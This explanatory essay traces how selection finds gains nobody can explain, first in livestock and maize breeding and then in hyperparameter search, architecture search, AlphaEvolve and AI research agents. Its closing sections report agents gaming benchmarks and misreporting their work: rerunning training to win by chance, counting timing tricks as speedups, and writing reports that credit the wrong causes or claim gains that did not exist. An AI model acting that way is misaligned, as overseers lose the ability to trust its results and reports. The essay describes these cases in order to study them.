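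Broilers suffer from leg and heart problems. *Leg disorders in broiler chickens* (Knowles et al., 2008) assessed 51,000 birds in British flocks at about 40 days old and found that 27.6% walked poorly and 3.3% could hardly walk. These rates varied considerably between flocks and depended partly on lighting and diet, so breeding was not the only cause. Fast growth also requires more oxygen than some birds' hearts and lungs can supply, which can lead to heart failure and ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen. Maxwell and Robertson surveyed 18 countries and estimated that 4.7% of broilers developed ascites in 1996.

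Breeding companies have since begun selecting for leg health, and some measure the oxygen in a bird's blood. *Twenty-five years of selection for improved leg health in purebred broiler lines* (Kapell et al., 2012) reports that leg defects became less common in one company's breeding lines while the birds continued to get heavier. The company supplied the data, which cover the ancestors of the birds on farms rather than the farm birds themselves.

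### How dairy cows lost fertility and regained it

In the United States, the average cow gave about 3,200 kilograms of milk in 1960 and about 8,250 in 2000. Better feeding and management helped, but genetic change accounts for roughly half of the rise. Meanwhile, it became harder to get cows pregnant. *Declining fertility in dairy cattle* (Royal et al., 2000) found that the share of first inseminations that succeeded in British herds fell from 55.6% in 1975–82 to 39.7% in 1995–98.

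Farmers could hardly miss this, since a cow has to calve to keep producing milk. But fertility seemed a poor target for breeders, because only about 4% of the variation between cows in the usual American measure is inherited. Breeders judge a bull by his daughters, and a standard formula gives the reliability of that judgement as

n / (n + k), where k = (4 − h²) / h²

Here n is the number of daughters and h² is the heritability, the inherited share of the variation. A reliability of 50% takes a dozen daughters for milk yield, which has a heritability of about 0.3, and 99 for fertility, which is less heritable. Low heritability also slows any decline in a trait, but breeders selected for milk so intensely and for so long that fertility fell anyway.

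Norwegian breeders began including fertility in their selection index in the early 1970s. A selection index is a weighted sum of several traits, so a bull whose daughters conceive easily can outrank one whose daughters give slightly more milk. The US Department of Agriculture added fertility to its main index in 2003, measured by the rate at which a bull's daughters become pregnant. From 2009, breeders could estimate a young bull's merit from his DNA before he had any daughters.

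In *Changes in genetic selection differentials and generation intervals in US Holstein dairy cattle as a result of genomic selection* (2016), García-Ruiz and colleagues found that the genetic trend for fertility had gone from almost flat to clearly upward, while milk yield continued to rise. Farmers also adopted better ways of timing insemination in these years, so more pregnancies on farms would not prove that breeding had worked. The genetic estimates are better evidence because they compare bulls whose daughters live under similar management. Breeders reversed much of the damage to fertility by measuring it and giving it a weight in selection, although they knew little about the physiology. Rauw and colleagues had thought that understanding the physiology behind such side effects might matter even more than selecting for more traits.

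One cause of lost pregnancies in Holstein cattle would have been hard to see in anyone's records. Pawnee Farm Arlinda Chief, a bull born in 1962, had thousands of daughters that gave a lot of milk, and about 14% of the DNA in American Holsteins now comes from him. He carried one damaged copy of a gene called APAF1. One damaged copy does no apparent harm, but an embryo that inherits one from each parent dies in the womb. The mutation therefore became a problem only when his descendants were common enough to mate with each other. Adams and colleagues (2016) identified it and estimated that it had caused 525,000 lost pregnancies worldwide. The first clue came in 2011, when geneticists noticed that no living animal had two copies of a certain stretch of DNA. Breeders can now test for the mutation and avoid mating two carriers.

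### The 1970 maize blight

Hybrid maize seed comes from crossing two lines in the same field. The seed-bearing plants must not pollinate themselves, so seed companies used to pay crews to pull off the tassels, which make the pollen. From the 1950s, companies increasingly saved this expense by using seed-bearing plants with a trait called Texas cytoplasm, which stops them from producing working pollen. The trait comes from mitochondrial genes, which a plant inherits only from its mother, so every hybrid with a Texas-cytoplasm mother also carried it. By 1970 it was in about 85% of American hybrid maize.

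That year a new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight spread from the South into the Midwest, and it was especially damaging to plants with Texas cytoplasm. The country lost about 15% of its corn crop, worth around a billion dollars, and the average yield fell from 85.9 to 72.4 bushels an acre. Farmers who had planted several hybrids to spread their risk found that nearly all of the hybrids shared the same weakness. Seed companies went back to ordinary cytoplasm and to removing tassels, and yields recovered in 1971.

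In 1961, two researchers in the Philippines, Mercado and Lantican, had already reported that maize with Texas cytoplasm was unusually susceptible to the disease there. American breeders gave this little weight because their own plants were doing well. Biologists later traced both the sterility and the susceptibility to one mitochondrial gene. Its protein lets the fungus's toxin make holes in the mitochondria, and plants that lose the gene become both fertile and resistant. Breeders using this cytoplasm therefore could not have had the cheap seed without the risk.

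### Missing conditions and missing traits

The blight, the bull's mutation and the trouble with Thompson's circuit on a second chip all came from conditions that were absent, or very rare, during selection. Lame chickens and infertile cows, by contrast, were common on the farms where breeders gathered their scores. The scores left these faults out, but anyone could learn about them by asking a farmer. Breeders can correct such faults by measuring the trait and giving it enough weight, though growth or milk yield may then improve more slowly.

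Missing conditions are harder to deal with because somebody has to think of them first. Thompson could add temperature to his tests because he knew it affects electronics. A maize breeder in 1960 could not have tested plants against a fungus strain that nobody had identified, but could have asked what would happen if a disease attacked the one thing most of the crop had in common.

The breeders would have said they could explain their gain. They knew exactly why Texas cytoplasm saved money, because plants without pollen need no crews to remove their tassels. But the breeders did not know how the cytoplasm stopped the pollen, and the weakness lay in that mechanism.

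## How do machine-learning developers find gains they cannot explain?

A machine-learning developer with enough computers can train and score fifty small networks overnight, while a maize breeder gets only one or two generations a year. The developer can often try a change faster than she can work out what it should do. Programs now do much of this work. Some adjust a network's settings or rearrange its structure, and more recent ones use a language model to rewrite code. People working by hand also find improvements they cannot explain, and theory has so far replaced only a small part of this trial and error.

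### Searching for settings

The simplest method is grid search. The lesion team lists a few values for each hyperparameter and tries every combination, so five learning rates and five batch sizes make 25 trials. With k values for each of d hyperparameters there are kᵈ combinations, so five values for each of six would take 15,625 trials. A grid also wastes trials when only one setting matters. If batch size makes no difference, the team's 25 trials have tested only five learning rates, five times each.

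Random search draws each combination at random from ranges the team has chosen. Twenty-five random trials test 25 different learning rates. Suppose the team wants at least one combination from the best 5%. Each trial misses with probability 0.95, so the chance that at least one of sixty trials hits is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

This formula does not include the number of hyperparameters, so sixty trials give the same chance with twenty hyperparameters as with two. The lesion team's fifty trials gave it a 92% chance.

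The guarantee covers only the best 5% of the combinations the team might have drawn, and these may all be poor if the team chose a poor range. If it draws learning rates evenly between 0.0001 and 0.1, about 90% of its trials will be above 0.01, so developers usually give each factor of ten an equal share instead. The formula also doesn't measure how much better the best 5% are than the rest, and a 95% chance of hitting the best 1% takes 299 trials. Even when one of the sixty trials is a hit, a mediocre combination may outscore it by luck. Nor does finding a good combination explain why it works.

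Random search ignores what earlier trials showed. In Bayesian optimisation, a program uses the results so far to fit a statistical model, which gives every untested combination x a predicted score μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x). The uncertainty is small near combinations the team has tried and large far away from them. The program then tries the combination with the highest value of, for example,

μ(x) + κσ(x)

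where κ sets how strongly it favours the unknown. Say κ is 1, and the model predicts 910 correct photographs for one combination, with an uncertainty of 3, and 900 for another, with an uncertainty of 15. The program tries the second, because 915 beats 913. It adds the result to its data, fits the model again and repeats. A developer can plot the fitted model and see that accuracy drops above a certain learning rate, but she will not learn from the plot what goes wrong there.

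These methods can use a lot of computing time on combinations that do badly from the start, so developers often stop weak candidates early. The lesion team might train 64 combinations for one hour each, the best 16 for four hours, the best four of those for 16 hours and the best one for 64. Each round takes 64 hours of computing, or 256 in total, whereas training all 64 combinations in full would take 4,096. But the team may discard combinations that start slowly and would have done well later. Networks with low learning rates often improve slowly at first and finish ahead, so the team might have dropped combination 37, whose learning rate was lower than most, after the first hour.

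### Searching for structures

Neural architecture search (NAS) applies the same loop to the structure of the network. A developer needs a space of possible structures, a strategy for searching it, and a way to estimate how good each structure is without using much compute.

Many searches design only a small block, called a cell, and repeat it to build the network. In *On the Security Risks of AutoML*, Pang, Xi and colleagues (2021) used a search space in which each connection in a cell can be one of ten operations. Most are convolutions, which combine each point of an image with its neighbours. Others average a small patch, pass their input through unchanged, or remove the connection. Eight connections with ten options each allow 100 million cells, even if the points they connect stay fixed.

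Google developed AmoebaNet using an evolutionary search. The search program keeps a population of networks, draws a random sample from it, and copies the best network in the sample with one random change to an operation or a connection. It then trains the copy, adds it to the population and removes the oldest network. Since even the best networks are eventually removed, a structure that scored well in one lucky training run stays in the population only if its descendants also score well when the program trains them from scratch.

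DARTS uses gradients, the same tool that sets a network's weights. A gradient shows how a small change in each number would affect the error, but a choice between ten operations does not come in small changes. DARTS therefore starts by using all ten at once. Each connection computes a weighted mixture of the operations, and the share of operation o is

exp(αₒ) / Σ exp(αⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the operations j on that connection, and each α is an adjustable number. With three operations whose α values are 2, 1 and 0, the shares are 67%, 24% and 9%. The program alternates between two steps, adjusting the network's weights to reduce the error on training data and then the α values to reduce the error on validation data. At the end it keeps only the operation with the largest share on each connection. This is much cheaper than training thousands of separate networks, but the finished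 network differs from the mixture that the search was improving, so the developer has to train and test it again.

Pang and colleagues used the same settings to train seven hand-designed networks and networks from ten NAS methods. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the hand-designed networks were between 95.1% and 96.8% accurate, while nine of the NAS networks were between 96.8% and 97.2%. The tenth method drew a network at random from the search space, and that network scored 96.7%, matching or beating six of the seven hand-designed networks. Much of the NAS networks' quality therefore came from the search space, which people had designed. The search contributed more on a harder set with 60 classes, where the random network scored 72.2% and the best NAS network 76.8%.

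Most neural architecture search (NAS) methods judge candidate networks before training is finished, so they favour structures that learn quickly at the start. Pang and colleagues link this preference to greater vulnerability to attack.

### Letting a language model rewrite the code

NAS developers decide in advance which changes the program may make. In May, Google DeepMind (2025) announced AlphaEvolve, in which a language model proposes changes to a program's code. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applied the system to a large set of mathematical problems, stresses that these changes are "not random character flips" but edits informed by the logic of earlier programs and the user's advice.

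*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repeatedly edits and tests programs. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that runs each candidate program and returns one or more scores. In each round, AlphaEvolve takes some earlier programs from a database, puts them into a prompt with their scores, and asks one of Google's Gemini models for an edit. It then runs and scores the edited program and adds it to the database. It gives new programs easy tests first, and runs slower, harder tests only on the promising ones.

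The language model can give a reason for its edit, as when it proposes a larger image classifier because this "will allow the model to learn more complex features". The evaluator runs the code without checking the reason, so a high-scoring edit beats a lower-scoring one even if its reason is worse. The model's proposals are much better informed than Schwefel's random changes to his nozzle, but the selection takes about as little account of why a change works as his did.

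One of AlphaEvolve's results assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while it still has processors free, and those processors then sit idle. For each machine that could run a job, let c be the share of its free processor capacity that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory. AlphaEvolve found the formula

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

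and the job goes to the machine with the highest score, subject to some other objectives. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free has c = m = 0.5 and scores −3. A machine with 4 processors and 80 gigabytes free has c = 0.5 and m = 0.1, and scores −5.8. The job goes to the first machine, which keeps 2 processors and 8 gigabytes free. The second would have been left with 2 processors and 72 gigabytes, most of which few jobs could use.

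An engineer can therefore see that the formula roughly favours machines on which the job uses up processors and memory in equal proportion. She can't see from the formula why these four terms, equally weighted, beat the alternatives, but she knows enough to guess which unusual jobs might cause trouble. The risk was also limited, because the formula only ranks machines that Google's scheduler has already found able to run the job. Novikov and colleagues tested it on recent workloads that had not been used in the search, then introduced it across the company's data centres, where it recovers an average of 0.7% of all computing resources.

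Novikov and colleagues preferred the code to a neural network for this ranking because it performed better and because engineers could more easily interpret it, debug it and predict what it would do. They made a similar point about a circuit in one of Google's chips. AlphaEvolve wrote its change in Verilog, the language hardware engineers use, so the chip's designers could check it. The gain was small because the change removed some unnecessary bits that other design software also caught later.

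AlphaEvolve also found a faster way to divide up a matrix multiplication used to train Gemini. The team collected the matrix sizes that developers used, then used half of them to search for a method and the other half to test it. The new method was 23% faster on average than the one experts had designed and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result in mathematics is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The school method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice gives 7 × 7 = 49 for 4 × 4 matrices. AlphaEvolve found its method by making 15 successive edits to a program that searches for such methods. One edit randomly replaces some of the numbers the program is working on, with a comment that this encourages exploration.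 Anyone can multiply out the 48 products and confirm that the answer is always right, without knowing whether that edit helped. For the data centres, however, engineers had only measurements to show that the formula would keep saving resources.

Google has since opened AlphaEvolve to its cloud customers, as its engineer Tamulevičius announced, and others have built open-source versions. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four open-source systems on mathematical problems and programming contests, using a language model to classify every edit. The most common kind of edit was hyperparameter tuning. Changes to a program's overall structure were less frequent but more likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier in the same run.

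The researchers then took programs from the middle of the mathematical runs, froze their structure and tuned the numbers in them by Bayesian optimisation, with only 24 trials each. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program matched or beat the best program of the whole run. In one run, 100 rounds of evolution reached a score of 0.521, while a tuned intermediate program scored 0.886. Fifteen programs is a small sample, and evolution had already supplied the structure that the researchers tuned. But the result suggests that the later part of many runs is an inefficient form of hyperparameter search. Some of the rise in score may not even be progress, since *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, warns that a run can get stuck in a loop where the score creeps up by chance.

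### Gains found by hand

Shazeer found the gated layers that he credited to divine benevolence without using a search program. Yann Dauphin and colleagues had published a gated layer in 2016, and Shazeer replaced its activation function with others already in use. A gated layer has three matrices of weights instead of the usual two, so he narrowed it from 3,072 units to 2,048 to keep the number of weights the same (2 × 3,072 = 3 × 2,048). He also left out dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, during the first stage of training. The only reason he gave was that the results were better.

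The results don't show which gated layer is best. GEGLU was best at predicting missing text. After further training on language tasks, ReGLU had the best average on one collection of tests and SwiGLU on another, while a gated layer with no activation function did best at answering questions about a passage. Shazeer ran this further training only once per model and reported the best score from any point in it, so luck may account for some of these differences. SwiGLU came first in only one of the four comparisons, yet Lyu and colleagues describe it as the usual choice in modern language models.

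A gain found by hand can be harder to explain than one found by automated search. An engineer can work out the purpose of AlphaEvolve's scheduling formula in a few minutes, but researchers took six years to explain gating even in part.

### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, accepted an award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for a paper he had written ten years earlier with Benjamin Recht. In his speech he made the controversial claim that "Machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). He meant that researchers had collected many tricks that worked well but that hardly anyone understood. "If you're building photo-sharing services, alchemy is fine", he wrote (quoted in Live Science's *Google AI Expert*), but he thought machine learning now mattered too much to society for developers to work this way.

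Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that inventions have nearly always come before the theory that explains them. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. He thought theorists prefer simple problems and take up a complicated one only when it becomes useful in practice.

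These examples show that engineers can build useful things without a theory, which Rahimi had not denied. They don't show that relying on such things is safe. The boilers of early steam engines, for instance, sometimes burst. LeCun's best argument was about the history of neural networks. They had worked well in many situations, but nobody could prove that training them would reach a good solution. According to LeCun, researchers therefore abandoned them for over ten years in favour of methods with better guarantees. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else. If he is right about the reason, the demand for theory delayed very useful technology.

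Rahimi and Recht answered that they had not demanded theory in that sense. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) they asked mainly for better experiments, of the controlled kind physicists run, and called "because it worked" a justification "of last resort". Their strongest argument is that improving one part of a system nobody understands can make the whole system worse. Developers adjust a network until the standard training methods can fit it. If someone later switches to a method that reduces the training error faster, the network can do worse on new data, because its design depends on the weaknesses of the old method. An engineer who keeps changes only because they score well can end up with parts that work together but that she can't safely replace.

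One of the speech's examples turned out to be wrong. Rahimi had described a training run ruined by a small change in how a computer rounded numbers, and presented it as a sign of how fragile training was. A colleague traced the failure to an ordinary bug, in which the rounding turned a setting of 0.999 into 1 and made the program divide by zero. This was the sort of simple investigation the two researchers wanted to see more often.

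Rahimi and LeCun disagreed about how much effort a researcher should put into explaining a method that already works, but neither thought developers should wait for a theory before using one. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods are important and speed up the work, and he asked experts like LeCun to share their intuitions as "simple experiments, simple theorems". He and several colleagues later proposed that researchers test new algorithms by ablation.

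Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) adds a comparison with cryptography, which it also likens to alchemy before modern theory. The comparison supports Rahimi, because a cipher's designer can send a thousand messages without trouble and learn very little about whether an enemy can read them.

### Where theory has replaced search

Developers have since begun to choose hyperparameters partly from theory. A company that trains a very large language model can't afford sixty trials at full size, so it would like to tune a small model and reuse the settings on the large one. But the best learning rate usually falls as a network gets wider, with more neurons in each layer.

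The reason is fairly simple. Suppose a neuron adds up signals from n others. One step of training tends to move its n weights in directions that reinforce each other, so if each weight moves by about η, the neuron's total changes by an amount proportional to nη. If the network becomes 16 times wider, the same learning rate changes the total 16 times as much. To keep the change the same size, the developer should divide the learning rate by 16. (This applies to Adam, a common training method that moves every weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient.)

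Maximal Update Parameterization, or muP, turns this reasoning into a set of rules. It writes the learning rate as

η = η₀ × widthᶜ

and derives the exponent c for each type of layer, along with rules for the size of the starting weights. In the example, c is −1. As Simon and colleagues explain, the derivation considers what happens as the width goes to infinity. If the numbers neither explode nor stop changing, only two outcomes are possible. Either the features that the network computes inside itself stay frozen during training, or they develop. Networks need to develop features for most tasks, so muP uses the scaling that allows it. The best η₀ then stays nearly constant as the width changes, and developers can find it with a small model.

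Tuning a small model instead of a large one can save a lot of compute. In 2022 Greg Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million weights and used the settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results of a GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as the training.

The rules specify how settings should change with width, but developers still have to find η₀ by search. The theory is also exact only for infinitely wide networks, and real ones are far from that. Simon and colleagues note that the method is useful only if the best settings stabilise quickly as width grows. They usually seem to, but researchers have only begun to explain why. Depth needs its own rules, and theorists have found two candidates. One makes each layer's contribution proportional to 1/depth, and the other makes it proportional to 1/√depth. Transformers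 trained under the two rules reach qualitatively different solutions, and it is not yet clear which rule theorists should focus on. Developers also enlarge models in other ways, such as by adding specialised sub-networks called experts, and the theory for these is less developed.

The rules for adjusting the learning rate to the batch size are simpler. With plain gradient descent, a developer who uses four times as many examples per step can multiply the learning rate by four, and training will follow nearly the same path. With Adam, she should multiply it by two, the square root of four. Engineers used the first rule before theorists had fully explained it, but the second was derived from theory.

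Researchers can also partly explain what the learning rate does. Training is like a ball moving down into a valley, where x is the ball's distance from the bottom, λ is the curvature of the valley and η is the learning rate. Each step of gradient descent multiplies x by (1 − ηλ), so the ball overshoots further every time if λ is greater than 2/η. In real networks, the curvature tends to rise during training until it reaches about 2/η and then stay there, so a higher learning rate steers the network towards flatter regions. This is a good account of how the learning rate affects the path of training when every step uses all the training data. The lesion team trained on batches of photographs instead, for which the theory is incomplete. Nobody can yet say in general when a flatter region makes a network better on new photographs.

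Simon and colleagues, who are optimistic overall, still wrote in April 2026 that training and using large models "remains more alchemy than science". Theorists can't yet explain why Adam works better than plain gradient descent for large language models, or predict from the data how quickly a model will improve as it grows. They have explained some parts of training separately, often by studying simplified networks. For instance, Lyu and colleagues' account of gating assumes that the network's internal features hardly change during training. The muP method was designed to avoid this, so the account may leave out part of why gating helps.

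## What happens when AI agents search for the improvements?

AlphaEvolve's language model suggests edits, and the rest of the system decides what to do with them. An AI agent has much more freedom. It is a language model that works through a long task using tools such as a code editor and a command line, so it can choose an idea, write the code, train a network, look at the results and decide what to try next.

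Companies now hand much of their research to agents. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses its most capable Claude models extensively in its own research and engineering, and that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that goes into its production systems. At OpenAI, agents do 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). People there still set the priorities, and they had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

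It is harder to say how much faster the research goes. According to Benzinga, Anthropic believed in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Outsiders can't settle the question from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found most informative. Much of that evidence could also be interpreted in more than one way. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that public discoveries of software vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply. It found no dramatic acceleration in public discoveries of optimisations, though the companies may be keeping theirs secret.

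### Reading the log

Suppose the lesion team gives its search to an agent, and one combination of settings scores very badly. The agent can open the training log, see that the gradients exploded in the first few minutes, lower the learning rate and try again, whereas a blind search would record the low score and move on.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, Anthropic, April 2026) gives this as a reason to prefer agents to evolutionary search, which uses only an idea's score. The agents in the study also ran ablations and dropped most of the components that contributed nothing. In development runs, they often tested an idea's main assumption with an experiment that took little compute before starting a full training run. They did worse when the researchers made them follow a fixed sequence of steps.

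An agent's search is therefore less blind than most automated searches, but the agent still chooses what to keep by its score. Agents also don't necessarily explore widely. When Wen and colleagues let nine agents choose their own directions, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas. Nine other agents, each given a different and deliberately vague hint about where to start, made much more progress.

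### Gains that carried over to new tests

The agents in the April study worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. The researchers chose this problem because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak model labels examples, for instance by saying which of two chatbot replies is better, and it makes many mistakes. The strong model trains on those labels, and a good method lets it end up better than its teacher. The score is called the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

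PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Each term is an accuracy on test data, and the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% right and the ceiling is 80%, a student that gets 65% has a PGR of 0.25.

Both models were small, with about half a billion and four billion weights. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on a set of chatbot replies, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, working 800 hours in total and costing about $18,000. The agents had much more working time than the researchers and were free to invent methods instead of tuning existing ones, but the difference is still very large.

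The 0.97 comes from a test set that Wen and colleagues acknowledge was essentially a validation set, because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and saw the PGR each time. For better evidence, the researchers tried two of the agents' methods on mathematics and coding problems, allowing themselves to adjust only the hyperparameters. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. It relied heavily on the guesses the strong model made before training, which were much poorer for code than for mathematics. Anyone who knew that beforehand would have had good reason to expect the method to do badly on code.

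The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems. It gained half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one with a PGR of 0.78, so we learn little from the trial about the method that reached 0.97. The tested method corrects the teacher's labels by comparing them with the strong model's own preferences, and on the production data those preferences were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited the preferences poorly. If so, the trial was not a proper test of the method, but it still shows that a method that produces a large gain on two small models can produce no clear gain elsewhere.

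Gains carried over more reliably in a follow-up in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten common faults in language models, including flattering users, inventing facts and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each method they proposed was used to train a model with two to seven billion weights for about half an hour.

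For each fault, the agents had to improve the model's scores on three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, the researchers measured what share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one a method had closed, then took the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average would be 0.33 but the geometric mean would be zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving on some benchmarks and neglecting others. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly harmed the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

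The researchers hid one benchmark for each fault from the agents. The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on all ten of these hidden benchmarks. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in nearly all audits in which another AI model made up new situations to provoke the fault. But when agents improved the score on only one benchmark, the result did not generalise.

This is good evidence that the agents found real improvements, though some of the hidden benchmarks were more demanding than others. For prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions planted in the material it is reading, the hidden benchmark tested the model while it used tools, which was quite different from the benchmarks the agents had worked on. For power seeking, the hidden benchmark consisted of more games from a collection the agents had already used. Chen and colleagues also checked for lost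 abilities in only three areas, so a method may have done damage they didn't measure.

A comparison with people is much weaker evidence. Twenty-eight safety researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues also point out that the winner's curse inflates the agents' score, because it was the best of about 150 scored methods.

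In a final trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct all ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best solution scored 65% on an audit, using only about 2,400 training examples. The released version, with all of Anthropic's safety training, scored 72%. This result is more encouraging than the one on Sonnet 4, but the agent had been trying to raise its score on the same kind of audit, so the 65% is again closer to a validation score than a held-out one.

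### Gains that disappeared

The agents in both studies also engaged in specification gaming. In April, some of them found patterns in the mathematics and coding data that let them get answers without using the teacher. The researchers had predicted none of this, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others. The researchers disqualified the entries in which they detected gaming.

Some of these tricks also worked on the harder problems that the researchers had set aside to test generalisation, because both sets shared the same patterns. This is much like testing the lesion program on a thousand unseen photographs, all taken with the same hospital cameras as the rest.

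In August, an AI monitor and a second AI review confirmed cheating behind 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In two thirds of these cases, the agent had trained the same model again to try to get a higher score by chance. "It's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model", one agent wrote. These agents were deliberately producing the winner's curse, which usually arises by accident. Only one of the 39 methods ranked in the top three for its fault, and Chen and colleagues included none of them in their reported results. The 2.4% counts only the cheating that the monitor recognised, and the researchers note that their agents were not trying hard to hide it.

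A speed test from 2026 shows more clearly how much of a measured gain can be false. Three models tried to shorten the time needed to train a small network to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the existing record was 1.98 seconds on one graphics processor. Each model had five attempts. Claude Fable 5 reduced the measured time by about 22%. The people running the test then removed the changes in its best solution that only affected the measurement, and timed what was left 200 times. It took 1.828 seconds, an improvement of 7.6%. Most of the apparent gain had disappeared, although the gap between 22% and 7.6% is not an exact measure of the gaming, because the agents' timer and the final one worked slightly differently.

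The remaining 7.6% was a new record, and it is easy to explain. The network trains on shrunken photographs first and full-sized ones later, so the early steps take less compute. Developers had already done this with larger images, but it had not appeared in the public CIFAR-10 records. Fable 5 came up with it in four of its five attempts.

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on the record. When they started from an older, slower program, they cut the measured time by about 23%. Most of the reduction came from shortening a training schedule that the testers had lengthened so that the starting program would reliably reach 94%. A manager who saw only the three percentages would have thought the models did about equally well.

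Gaming also makes it hard to measure the agents themselves. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. METR detected more cheating attempts than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent set-up.

### Inventing a method, and answering a question

A faster CIFAR-10 program improves something that already exists. The research group Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent a new training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, called InnovationEval. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time, no internet access, and a strong existing method to beat.

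On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. The figure was 15% when the researchers compared scores after similar training times and excluded improvements outside the task's scope. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although the agent reported that it had. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would make a useless method look better, and their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

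The test covers only one invention, and the agents might have done better on another. But two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper in training and still did not match its results, so a shortage of ideas was not the agents' only difficulty. Fable 5.1 started to build the human method but gave up after several bad results. An agent that abandons an idea after a few low scores has the same weakness as the evolutionary search that Wen and colleagues criticised, even though the agent can read the logs.

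Other research has no agreed score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two conference papers that were not yet public. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and further credit for experiments. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' versions and rejected both, giving one an overall mark of 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

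The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas closely resembled those of the human authors. But they tested them on small hand-made or synthetic datasets, then presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with over half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers had told them about many of the faults that human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

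The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, which may have made them harsher. Two papers is a very small sample, but a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in nearly all the same ways. The agents in the April and August studies could tell within hours whether an idea had helped, and they used that information very well. The agents that wrote the papers had to judge for themselves whether an experiment was worth anything, and were bad at it.

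### Explanations that were wrong

Unlike most search programs, an agent can also write a report on why its method works. A developer might hope that such reports would solve the problem of unexplained improvements.

The reports from InnovationEval are not encouraging. Both agents described the mechanisms of their methods in detail, although those mechanisms did little to raise the score. They also barely mentioned earlier work, although their reasoning showed that they had relied on it. Owen and Bye say that the reports were not directly untrue. A reader would have learned how each method was built, but been misled about what had raised the score.

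The same thing happened in one of Fable 5's attempts at the CIFAR-10 record. Its changes made almost no real difference to the speed, but in its final report it credited the progress to several components that were already in the program it was given. It also claimed to have started from a time of about 12 seconds, but the first recorded time for that attempt was about 2.17 seconds. In another attempt, Opus 4.8 listed the idea of starting with smaller images but wrongly stated that a well-known solution already used it, so it never tried the change that later set the record.

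EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* describes a larger test, in which Carnegie Mellon and several US national laboratories assessed 135 papers by AI agents and found integrity defects in 114.

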